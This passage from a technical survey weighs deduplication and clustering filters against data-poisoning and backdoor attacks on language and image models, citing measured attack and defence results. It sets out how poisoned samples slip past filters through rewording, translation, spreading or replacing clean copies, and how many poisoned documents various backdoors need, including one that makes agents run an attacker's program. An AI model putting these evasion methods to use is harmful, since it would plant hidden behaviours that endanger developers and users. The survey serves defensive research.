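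This comparison alone doesn't prove that repetition is the cause, since heavily copied text such as advertisements may also be easier to predict. In a more direct experiment, Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models, one trained on C4 and one on a deduplicated version. The first reproduced 1,427,212 different training sequences of 400 characters, and the second reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

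Deduplication that cuts ten copies of a passage to one would greatly weaken an attack meant to make a model recite that passage. It may not weaken a backdoor attack at all, because poisoned samples that share only a trigger and a target need not contain any repeated passage that a filter could detect.

### SemDeDup step by step

Phrase matching misses two sentences that express the same meaning in different words. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, look for such pairs, and for similar images, by comparing embeddings. The method has four steps:

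1. Compute an embedding for every sample with a pretrained model. For images they used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and for text a small language model.
2. Divide the embeddings into k groups with k-means, which finds k centres and assigns each sample to the nearest. They used 50,000 groups for images and 11,000 for text.
3. Within each group, compute the cosine similarity of every pair, and count two samples as duplicates if their cosine distance is below a threshold ε.
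4. From each set of duplicates, keep the sample least similar to the group's centre and delete the others.

On Abbas and colleagues' main dataset, LAION-440M, a set of 440 million image-caption pairs from the web, the grouping cuts the number of similarity calculations from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to about 5 × 10¹². However, the method misses duplicates that fall in different groups. Abbas and colleagues estimate that it still found between 89% and 95% of the duplicates, depending on the threshold. If a tight cluster of poisoned samples lies across a boundary between groups, one sample can survive in each group.

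SemDeDup's pseudocode differs from a greedy threshold in a way that matters for security. It sorts each group by distance from the centre and deletes any sample within ε of an earlier one, even if it has already deleted that earlier one. On the line of samples at 0, 0.9, 1.8 and so on, a greedy threshold of 1 keeps every second sample, but SemDeDup's rule keeps only the first, because each later sample is within 1 of the one before it.

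Under this rule, at most one member of a tight cluster survives within a group, as with a greedy threshold, and an attacker can't save half the poisoned samples by stringing them out in a chain. The rule is also more stable. If an attacker inserts a sample at −0.5, the rule deletes the sample at 0, but every later decision stays the same, provided the insertion doesn't move the groups or their centres. But a long chain of clean samples also shrinks to one, so a deleted sample may have no close substitute left in the training set.

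LAION-440M was very repetitive. One group contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Even with ε = 0.00095, which catches little except altered versions of the same picture, the filter removed a fifth of the data. It removed 37% at ε = 0.07, half at 0.124 and 80% at 0.26, where different photographs of similar objects also count as duplicates.

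### How accuracy falls as more data goes

Abbas and colleagues trained new CLIP models on the remaining data and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The models had to match each photograph to a class name without having trained on ImageNet. For comparison, the researchers also removed data at random.

| Share of LAION-440M kept | ImageNet accuracy, SemDeDup | ImageNet accuracy, random removal |
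|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| 80% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| 63% (random: 60%) | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 68.3% | not tested |
| 40% | 66.9% | 64.8% |
| 20% | 60.2% | 58.9% |

Removing half the data lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, while removing 80% lowered it by 8.5 points. Each model made 32 passes through its own training set, so halving the data also halved the training time. Deduplication added less than 1% to the compute needed for a full training run. Training on the deduplicated half for as many steps as on the full set gave an accuracy of 68.9%, slightly above the full-set result.

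In the table, removing a random fifth of the data lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so a developer who needs only a small reduction in data gains little accuracy from a more careful filter.

Abbas and colleagues also report that average accuracy over 24 tasks rose from 54.1% on the full data to 55.7% with 63% of the data kept. That gain is weak evidence because accuracy on one task, recognising MNIST's handwritten digits, went from 33% on the full data to 49% with 63% kept and 23% with half kept. The paper also gives two different averages for the half-size set, 52.4% and 54.6%, and the individual task scores agree with the lower one.

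A large loss of accuracy in particular classes may not show up in the average. When only a fifth of the data was kept, SemDeDup beat random removal on ImageNet but did worse on tests that require telling similar things apart.

| Task | Full data | SemDeDup, 20% kept | Random, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 81.4% | 63.3% | 71.6% |
| Flower species | 67.9% | 45.2% | 58.2% |
| Pet breeds | 90.6% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
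| Aircraft models | 12.7% | 4.4% | 8.9% |

A likely reason is that photographs of two similar car models have similar embeddings, so at a loose threshold the filter treats one as a duplicate of the other. The captions might have distinguished the models, but SemDeDup compared only the images. With 40% of the data kept, the two methods performed almost equally well on cars and flowers.

SemDeDup did better on unusual images, beating random removal at every dataset size on six test sets of sketches, odd viewpoints and other departures from ordinary photographs. With a fifth of the data kept, its average accuracy was 51.2%, against 46.3% for random removal. A rare class whose pictures vary widely should therefore lose few images to this kind of filtering, because its members have few close neighbours. Classes whose members look alike are at risk, whether they are rare or common.

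Deduplication saves less when a dataset has less repetition. On C4, a model trained after SemDeDup removed 20% of the documents matched the performance of one trained after ordinary phrase-based deduplication, which removed about 4%. On a less carefully selected set of 233 million LAION images, a model trained on the 55% that SemDeDup kept reached 63.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 64.6% for the full set and 61.3% for a random subset of the same size.

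A model may also need repetition to learn some facts. Lee and colleagues point out that a model must memorise facts to answer factual questions without a reference text, and Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work that makes the same point. Neither group measured how much deduplication reduces factual recall. Lee and colleagues add that credits to a source often recur across documents. A filter for repeated passages might delete the credit but leave the content, and the model would then learn the content without its source.

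The accuracy figures also don't show that the poisoned share rises when a filter keeps a few widely scattered poisoned samples. Removing half of LAION-440M would roughly double that share, and keeping only a fifth would multiply it by about five.

### Picking a few thousand instructions

Developers select data much more strictly when they fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset so that it follows instructions. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEITA, a method that chose 6,000 samples, each an instruction with a response, from a pool of 300,000. One trained model rates each sample's complexity and another rates its quality. DEITA multiplies the two ratings and sorts the pool by the result. It then goes down the list, accepting a sample only if it differs enough from every sample already accepted, until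 it has 6,000.

This filter is greedy and considers the best-rated samples first. As printed, the rule accepts a sample if its "cosine distance" to the nearest accepted one is below 0.9, which would favour samples close to those already chosen. The rule makes sense only if "distance" here means cosine similarity, in which case the filter rejects any sample within a cosine distance of 0.1 of an accepted one.

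To test the diversity rule by itself, Liu and colleagues restricted the pools to samples with similar ratings. They then chose 6,000 samples by each of three methods, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each set, and scored the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10.

| Selection method | Pool of 300,000, higher quality | Pool of 100,000, more redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.82 | 4.34 |
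| Variety of topic tags | 6.10 | 4.46 |
| Embedding distance | 6.17 | 4.68 |

Selecting by embedding distance scored about a third of a point higher than random selection in both pools. Its lead over topic tags was only 0.07 in the first pool, too little to show that embeddings are the better measure there. The full method, which combines ratings and distance, scored 6.46. Training on 3,000 chosen samples worked about as well as training on all 300,000, and performance eventually fell as the selection grew.

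The embedding model also mattered. DEITA took its embeddings from the language model it was going to fine-tune, and results stayed well above the random baseline for thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9. With a separate model built for sentence similarity, performance dropped markedly as the threshold changed.

When only 6,000 samples are kept from a pool of 300,000, a poisoned sample's rating is very important. Two hundred poisoned samples are 0.07% of the pool, but they can make up 3.3% of the final set, a fifty-fold increase, if they all rank highly and are different enough to pass the distance rule. If they form one tight cluster, at most one gets in. An attacker therefore has good reason to write varied, polished samples, which might also look better to a human reviewer.

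### Why the problem grows with scale

As models get bigger, texts that share a meaning produce more similar loss gradients. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered each of 1,000 web documents in several ways, for example by dropping words, changing capital letters or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. They then compared the loss gradients of the original and altered versions. In more capable models, the altered versions' gradients were consistently closer to the original's than those of unrelated documents were, but this was not true of some altered versions in weaker models.

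They summarise the effect with an idealised formula. If n documents express K equally common meanings, they provide about as much independent training signal as

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

unrelated documents. Here ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a document's meaning, as opposed to its wording, determines its gradient. A million documents with 100,000 meanings are worth about 500,000 if ρ is 0.1, but only about 167,000 if ρ is 0.5. The same dataset is therefore more redundant for a stronger model.

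The result probably applies to poisoned text too, although Kazdan and colleagues did not test any. A planted document and its translation share almost no phrases, so MinHash would keep both. But a large model may learn from them almost as if they were copies. An embedding filter could catch the pair if its embedding model places translations close together.

Larger datasets also contain closer neighbours. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from an already deduplicated web collection. As expected, documents became more similar to their nearest neighbours as the sample grew, but beyond about ten million documents the similarity rose much faster than the initial trend. For a collection of AI-written text, this faster rise began at about a tenth of that size. A developer who keeps the same distance threshold as a dataset grows will therefore discard a growing share of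 clean samples.

To estimate the harm from redundancy, the researchers trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on limited pools of documents. Redundancy hardly harmed the smaller models, but the harm rose quickly for larger ones. These runs used exact repeats as a pessimistic substitute for documents that share meaning, so the amount of harm from such documents may be different.

### Filters in current use

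Embedding-based deduplication is now routine. NVIDIA includes SemDeDup's steps in its software for preparing training data. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which presents a set of models trained on video, used a similar method with 10,000 groups and removed about 30% of the training clips.

Thresholds vary widely. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which adapts a language model to manufacturing text, deletes documents within a distance of 0.15 of another. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to check claims, keeps the first claim and drops later ones whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.70 (a distance of 0.30 or less). According to *CuraWeb* (2026), a web-text project, existing methods typically use a fixed cut-off, such as a similarity of 0.95, but the same number can mean very different degrees of likeness in different embedding models. So a developer can't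 safely copy a threshold from another project, or tell from the number alone how tight a poisoned cluster must be for the filter to catch it.

The unit of comparison matters as much as the threshold. *ManufactuBERT* splits a long document into pieces of 512 tokens, embeds each piece and averages the results. Suppose an attacker puts the same poisoned passage into two long documents, each with nine other pieces, all unrelated to one another. If every embedding has length 1 and unrelated pieces are at right angles, the two averages have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Real web text is less varied than that, but averaging still hides the shared passage. Lee and colleagues' search for repeated runs of 50 tokens would find it.

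*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, offers exact, phrase-based and embedding-based deduplication. For ordinary instruction data, its exact method computes a hash (a short code that identical inputs share) from the instruction and response together. If an attacker attaches the same response to a thousand different instructions, each pair has a different hash, so the exact method removes none of them.

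### Tests against planted samples

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) directly tests exact duplicate removal. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up entries in a database before it answers. The attacker plants entries in that database instead of in the training data. For each target question, made up of an image and a text, the attacker added five image-text pairs designed to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. The system retrieved the three closest entries and passed them to the model.

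They tried two versions. In the copied version, all five entries for a question paired the question's own image with different texts. In the varied version, an image generator produced a picture for each text, and the attacker then changed the picture's pixels slightly so that the entry would match the question. The defence hashed every image and deleted repeats. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on 50 questions from each of two databases.

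| Database and attack | No defence | After removing exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, copied images | 98% | 54% |
| OVEN, copied images | 96% | 78% |
| InfoSeek, varied images | 94% | 94% |
| OVEN, varied images | 88% | 88% |

Duplicate removal worked as intended on the copied attack, leaving one entry out of five, but that entry still misled the model on more than half of the questions. The same reduction might help more in a training set, because a backdoor usually needs many training samples, while a single planted entry can mislead a model that reads it while answering. Duplicate removal deleted nothing from the varied attack because no two of its images were identical. An attacker using copies could also avoid removal by changing one pixel in each.

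An embedding filter might have done better against the varied images, because the attack's entries must all resemble the same question in the retrieval system's embedding, which also makes them resemble each other. If two entries each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the question, their similarity to each other must be at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or 0.805. A threshold of 0.80 would always catch that pair, but the 0.95 threshold that *CuraWeb* describes as typical might miss it.

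*PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes an attack that makes a language model reproduce a copyrighted text, and tests a training-data filter as a defence. The attacker plants samples that contain short fragments of the text, repeating each fragment in several samples that otherwise differ. The proposed filter, ParrotTrap, scores each sample by the largest number x for which at least x of its phrases each occur in at least x other samples, and removes samples with high scores. For example, a sample scores at least 5 if five of its phrases each occur in at least five other samples.

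Against the stronger attacks, ParrotTrap removed over 85% of the poisoned samples and under 20% of the clean ones. In a set of 10,000 clean and 200 poisoned samples, those rates would leave more than 8,000 clean and fewer than 30 poisoned, reducing the poisoning rate from 1.96% to below 0.4%. ParrotTrap had trouble separating poisoned from clean samples in the weaker attacks. The filter catches poisoned samples because it measures similarity in the fragments, which this attacker has to repeat. It also removes a larger share of the clean data than the phrase-based deduplication of C4, which removed 3% of the documents.

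Repetition is also common in source code used as training data. Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that duplicates in code datasets make models worse at understanding code. Kandpal and colleagues leave open how much duplication explains the success of privacy attacks on models trained on code.

### Whose copy survives

When a dataset is deduplicated, one contributor's data can affect whether another's stays in the training set, as the attack with planted spokes showed. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that deduplication, though often meant to protect privacy, can weaken it.

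Kandpal and colleagues recommend deduplication even for developers who train with differential privacy, because a dozen near-copies of one record can still have a large effect together. Removing the extra copies helps, but the privacy calculation must then cover the filtering as well as the training.

A poisoner can use the same dependency to remove or replace clean samples. If the filter deletes every sample that has a duplicate, an attacker can get someone's document removed by uploading a copy of it. If the filter keeps one sample from each group, the attacker needs to supply the version it will keep. The *Cosmos* filter keeps the highest-resolution video, so an altered copy at a higher resolution would replace the original. DEITA keeps the highest-rated sample. *CuratorKIT* stores the embeddings of accepted samples between runs, which favours whoever contributed first.

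Abbas and colleagues found that the choice of which near-duplicate to keep hardly affects clean accuracy. With 40% of LAION-440M kept, ImageNet accuracy was 66.9% whether they kept the samples farthest from the group's centre or random ones, and 66.7% if they kept the nearest ones. A developer could therefore choose at random with almost no loss of accuracy, which would stop an attacker from getting a copy kept every time by making it look better. But if an attacker plants 99 near-copies of one clean sample, a random choice would still keep one of the attacker's copies 99 times out of 100.

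## Language-model fine-tuning data in which poisoned responses look alike

When an attacker wants a language model to produce a particular insult or false statement, the poisoned responses often share wording even if the prompts are unrelated. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on this pattern, called RFTC (reference filtration and TF-IDF clustering). Like a diversity filter, RFTC removes samples that are close together, but it evaluates whole groups of responses instead of each sample's neighbour distance.

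In the experiments, the attacker adds a trigger to the prompt and a fixed sentence, such as "But I may be lying to you," to an otherwise correct response. There were three kinds of trigger: odd strings of letters such as "GF", pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", and a particular sentence structure. The first two kinds each had three versions, each with its own malicious sentence, while the sentence structure had only one version.

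### How RFTC works

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. In its basic form, the number for a word w is

(how often w occurs in the text) × ln(N / N_w)

where N is the number of texts and N_w is the number of texts that contain w. Among 10,000 responses, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of ln 100, or about 4.6, each time it occurs. A word found in 9,000 gets about 0.1. Two responses are therefore close together if they share rare words.

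Suppose 100 poisoned responses all end with the same five words, which no clean response contains. Each also has eight other words that no other poisoned response uses and that are as rare in the dataset as the first five. All thirteen words have the same weight, so any two poisoned responses have a cosine similarity of 5/13 and a cosine distance of about 0.62. Two clean responses with no words in common have a distance of 1.

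RFTC uses these distances in the last two of its four steps:

1. Give each prompt to a reference model, a small model trained for the same task, and record its output.
2. Split the training response into short sentences. For each one, compute the percentage of its consecutive word pairs that also occur in the reference output. If the lowest percentage is below 10, mark the sample as suspicious.
3. Compute TF-IDF for the suspicious responses and divide them with k-means into at most ten groups, stopping when another group would make them only slightly tighter.
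4. Compute the average distance between each group's members and its centre. Keep the group with the largest average and delete all the others.

Step 2 uses the worst-matching sentence because one planted sentence hardly changes the overall match of a long response. Chen and colleagues chose word pairs after finding that single words matched too easily, even in poisoned responses, while three-word sequences were often missing from good responses.

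The average in step 4 is the intra-class distance. For a large group of unit-length vectors in which every pair has cosine similarity s, this distance is about √(1 − s). It is 0.78 for the poisoned responses above and 1 for clean responses that share no words. The poisoned responses only have to be closer together than the clean ones, so they need not be near-duplicates.

### Results on translation and question answering

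Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese–English translation datasets, IWSLT2017 and WMT18, and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on each filtered dataset. For translation, the task score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with a human translation. For CoQA, it is the percentage of outputs that contain the correct answer. The ranges below cover the three kinds of trigger.

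| Dataset | Poisoned samples removed | Attack success, before → after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 | 96.2–97.6% | 90.1–91.8% → 0% | 52.1–52.4 | 52.0–52.2 |
| WMT18 | 99.7–99.8% | 79.9–91.3% → 0% | 48.1–48.8 | 46.4–48.6 |
| CoQA | 95.9–98.2% | 88.0–98.7% → 0% | 65.8–69.7 | 64.3–70.9 |

In all nine cases, RFTC removed 0.0% of the clean samples, and the poisoned samples it missed were too few to plant the backdoor.

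They compared it with four other defences. ONION looks for words that make a prompt less predictable. Back-translation translates each prompt into another language and back, in the hope of removing the trigger. The BERTScore defence rewrites a prompt and checks how much a backdoored model's output changes. GraCeFul clusters samples by their gradients and discards the smaller cluster. The next table gives the results on CoQA when the triggers were letter strings.

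| Defence | Poisoned samples caught | Clean samples flagged | Correct answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 65.8% | 98.0% |
| ONION | 100% | 58.7% | 61.0% | 0% |
| Back-translation | 38.8% | 0% | 73.9% | 98.7% |
| BERTScore | 61.5% | 74.2% | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| GraCeFul | 100% | 20.0% | 63.7% | 0% |
| RFTC | 96.1% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0% |

It helps to look at the responses because an attack can survive the removal of its trigger from the prompts. Back-translation removed the trigger from 98% of the CoQA samples poisoned with pairs of interjections, yet the attack still succeeded 96.7% of the time. The malicious sentences stayed in the training data, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewritten prompts can become new triggers for them.

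On unpoisoned data, RFTC still removed 4.7% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.4% of CoQA. Step 4 treats only one group as clean, so RFTC deletes samples whenever k-means finds two or more groups.

### Why the reference model comes first

Clustering alone did badly when poison was scarce. In a sample of 10,000 IWSLT2017 translations, 1% of them poisoned with the sentence-structure trigger, it caught 99% of the poison but also flagged 43.8% of the clean samples. At poisoning rates of 2% and 5%, it flagged no clean samples. This is probably because k-means minimises the total distance to the group centres, and 100 poisoned samples contribute little to that total. Splitting the clean data by topic can reduce the total more than separating out the poison, and step 4 then discards one of the topics.

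The reference model raises the share of poison before the clustering starts. In the same test, it marked all 100 poisoned samples as suspicious, along with about 1,455 (14.7%) of the 9,900 clean ones. Poison made up about 6.4% of these suspicious samples, compared with 1% of the full set, which put it above the 5% at which clustering alone worked. The filtering also left fewer samples to cluster. Chen and colleagues could not cluster the full IWSLT2017 dataset directly, even with 256 gigabytes of memory.

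RFTC is less consistent at low poisoning rates than the main results suggest. With letter-string triggers at the 1% setting, it removed only 65.4% of the poisoned samples. That is close to two thirds, and there were three malicious sentences, so k-means probably grouped the samples containing one of them with the clean data. Clustering alone also gave results near one or two thirds in other runs (67.8%, 65.9% and 33.1%). The reported scores imply that each sentence was in about 1% of the 10,000 samples. If so, roughly 100 poisoned samples, all with the same malicious sentence, stayed in the training set.

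The reference model need not be large. One with 2 million parameters flagged 29.7% of the clean samples, but one with 22 million flagged 15.4%, only slightly more than the 13.8% flagged by a model with 610 million. The reference model can even have a backdoor, as long as it differs from the one in the fine-tuning data. A harder requirement to meet is that good responses to the same prompt should resemble each other. Two good translations of a sentence share many word pairs, but this may not be true of two good short stories, which can have almost none in common. The reference model would therefore mark most clean samples as suspicious for open-ended requests, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

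### What a plain diversity filter would do

A greedy threshold on the same TF-IDF distances could also remove some of the poisoned responses, but only if the threshold is high. In the example with five shared words out of thirteen, the poisoned responses are 0.62 apart, so a threshold of 0.3 would keep all 100 of them, while a threshold of 0.65 would keep only one for each malicious sentence.

Such a loose threshold would also delete clean responses that happen to share a phrase. For example, Chen and colleagues print the clean translation "The meeting was called to order at 10.10 a.m." Official records presumably contain many such sentences with different times, and a plain filter would keep few of them. RFTC has a way to distinguish this harmless repetition from the attacker's, because a competent translation model would produce the same sentence.

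The problem is worse for short answers. If a filter compared only the answers in CoQA, it would keep one "yes" and reject every later one as an exact copy, so the developer would lose most of the yes-or-no questions. The filter would also catch the poison, because two answers that each have a different single word before "But this is a wrong answer" share six of their seven words, which puts them about 0.14 apart if all the words have equal weight. RFTC clusters each CoQA question together with its answer, which makes clean samples more distinct.

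An attacker could also widen the cluster without changing the malicious sentence. With 45 other words in each response instead of eight, the five shared words would make up a tenth of the total and the distance would rise from 0.62 to 0.9. Planting more samples has a similar but smaller effect, because TF-IDF gives less weight to words as they become common. With 500 poisoned responses instead of 100, the distance in the original example would be 0.79. Longer responses would also weaken RFTC's clustering, but not its reference step, which checks each sentence separately. An attacker who rewords the malicious sentence every time would probably evade the clustering entirely. Chen and colleagues did not test this and leave subtler attacks to future work.

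### When only a word or a sentence pattern repeats

According to *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a backdoored model has memorised part of a sample, called an element. An element may be a word, a phrase, a grammatical structure or a style of writing. The deduplication studies in the previous section measured how often models reproduce entire repeated passages, but the text around an element can be different every time.

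Whole-sample distance is a poor way to find a small element that poisoned samples share. Suppose an attacker inserts the meaningless word "tq" into many twenty-word film reviews and labels them all as positive. If all words have equal weight and two poisoned reviews share only "tq", their cosine distance is 0.95, so a diversity filter would keep both.

Wang and colleagues support their view with a bound on how often a trigger fails. Let n be the number of training samples that contain the trigger, and suppose that training picks one of d possible models. With probability at least 1 − η, the failure rate on new triggered inputs is less than

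(failure rate on the n training samples) + √((ln d + ln(1/η)) / (2n))

The second term shrinks as n grows, so the attacker gets a better guarantee when the trigger appears more often. But for a real neural network, d is so large that the bound exceeds 1 at any realistic n. An upper bound on failure also can't show that a rare trigger must fail. The paper's claim that a backdoor needs repeated elements therefore rests on its experiments.

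In those experiments, the attack success rate rose steeply with the number of poisoned samples. Wang and colleagues poisoned SST-2, a set of 6,920 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, and trained BERT, a widely used text model, to classify them. The attack success rate stayed below 50% with 25 or fewer poisoned samples, but reached 89.5% with about 59 and 95.0% with about 69.

Their defence, Bad Memorization Cleanser, searches for the element directly. It first trains a model on the poisoned data and lists every element that occurs in more than 0.5% of the samples. In SST-2, this cuts 15,104 different words to 368 candidates. It then inserts each candidate into samples that lack it. If at least 85% of the model's predictions change to one label, the defence treats the candidate as a trigger and deletes every sample that contains it. Finally, it trains a new model on the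 remaining samples.

Wang and colleagues tested the defence on three datasets with four kinds of trigger: a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure and a biblical style. It lowered the average attack success rate from 93.41% to 11.20% and average clean accuracy from 92.74% to 91.89%. Much of the remaining 11% is ordinary classification error. For example, with the grammatical trigger on SST-2, attack success was 35.7% after the defence and 29.9% for a model trained with every poisoned sample removed. Awkwardly restructured sentences are hard to classify even without poisoning.

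The defence can mistake a natural pattern for an attack. In a dataset of posts labelled for offensive language, it also flagged three common insults, because posts containing them are nearly always labelled "offensive". Wang and colleagues say that deleting those posts had no significant effect. However, clean accuracy in that case was 90.2%, compared with 94.2% to 94.9% after the defence dealt with the other three triggers on the same dataset.

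The 0.5% cut-off may be a bigger weakness in larger datasets. It is 35 samples in SST-2 but 5,000 in a dataset of a million. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed share, the attacker can stay below the cut-off by targeting a large enough dataset.

### How much poison has to remain

The number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than their share for some simple backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so at that ratio the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned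 documents, which taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 made little difference.

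A diversity filter that removes mostly clean data would therefore hardly strengthen backdoors like these. But to stop such a backdoor, the filter has to reduce the number of poisoned documents below a certain level, however large the dataset is. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter that removes 97% of them leaves 300, which is enough for the gibberish attack. It would have to remove 99% to leave 100.

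Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Two documents had little in common except the trigger, so a filter that looks for similar text would struggle to remove any of them. A filter for text quality might do better, since it could reject the gibberish.

Further training on clean data may weaken the effect of any poison that remains. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate was close to 100% at first and slowly declined over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. How fast it declined depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier training, in ways they could not yet explain.

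### More complex behaviour needs more poison

A backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command appears to need far more than 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make these agents download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared.

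To vary the poison, the researchers had a language model write documents on 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields, in up to 50 styles, including forum answers and software manuals. The documents all linked the trigger to the command. In the more successful version, the documents stated this link in ordinary prose as if it were a fact. A filter that compares whole documents would probably keep most of them, although the researchers did not test one. They argue that a filter would need to catch nearly all of the poison.

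The headline attack success rate for the largest model is 92.7%, but this counts a prompt as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The average rate in a single attempt was 50.9%. Both figures are for a trigger that can occur naturally, a file path containing a particular company's name. When the trigger was a rare string of characters placed in the agent's input, the rates were 10.5% in 32 attempts and 1.8% in one. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. The actual rate was much lower, so the successes were concentrated on a small set of prompts.

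This attack weakened sharply at lower poisoning rates. The researchers tested these rates with the rare string on the largest model, with one training run per rate. Success again means that the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts.

| Poisoning rate | Approximate number of documents | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

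The difference between the last two rows is probably noise. A filter that removed 90% of this poison would have made the attack much less reliable, although the backdoor persisted even at the lowest rate. The contrast with the gibberish attack suggests that thinning helps more against complicated behaviour. However, Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish attack straight after pretraining, while this backdoor had to survive three further stages of clean training.

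A wide range of filters can fail to remove enough poison to stop an attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including several that look for suspicious samples in an embedding.

### Clean data can make poison stronger

Mixing clean samples with poisoned ones can strengthen an attack rather than dilute it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written without the instruction for prompts that did not mention Michael, the model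 answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned him and to none of the others.

Longer training does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as on the full mixture still gave 0%, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data gave at most 4.0%.

Clarke and colleagues found similar effects in other settings. In one, they fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although none of the poisoned images showed those digits. When the fine-tuning data also included 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, this rose to 60.5%.

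The researchers attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned samples. Every poisoned list contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name Michael), so from these lists alone the model could learn to associate German with either one. Clean lists have the same task but no German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The clean data has to resemble the poison for this to work. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German responses disappeared.

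This matters for a developer who finds a suspicious cluster and tests it by training a model on it alone. The model may behave normally, although the same samples would plant a backdoor as part of the full dataset. If most of the data is poisoned, removing only some of the poisoned samples could also strengthen the backdoor. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate of German responses was 0% when all the lists were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. An outsider who plants a few samples in a large collection would rarely poison such a high share of it, but a supplier who sells a developer a whole dataset could.

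Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean samples, the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, while a and c describe how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the 5,000 poisoned lists have a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean lists. If a filter then removed half of the clean lists, the strength would fall only to 0.75. Cutting the poisoned lists to 500 would lower it to 0.25, and cutting them to 50 would lower it to 0.03. In the measured results, a model trained with 100,000 clean lists needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn to answer Michael in German.

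## Speech and security classifiers: removing clusters and counting the poison that remains

A greedy threshold reduces a tight cluster to one member, whether or not the cluster is poisoned. Other defences delete suspicious clusters whole, so they depend on identifying the poisoned ones correctly. Suppose a training set contains a cluster of 200 poisoned images and another of 200 clean photographs of one rare bird. Thinning leaves one image from each. Deleting the poisoned cluster removes all the poison and keeps all 200 photographs, but deleting the wrong cluster loses the photographs and keeps all the poison.

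In return, as with RFTC, the poisoned samples only have to be separable from the clean data.

### Separation in the poisoned model's features

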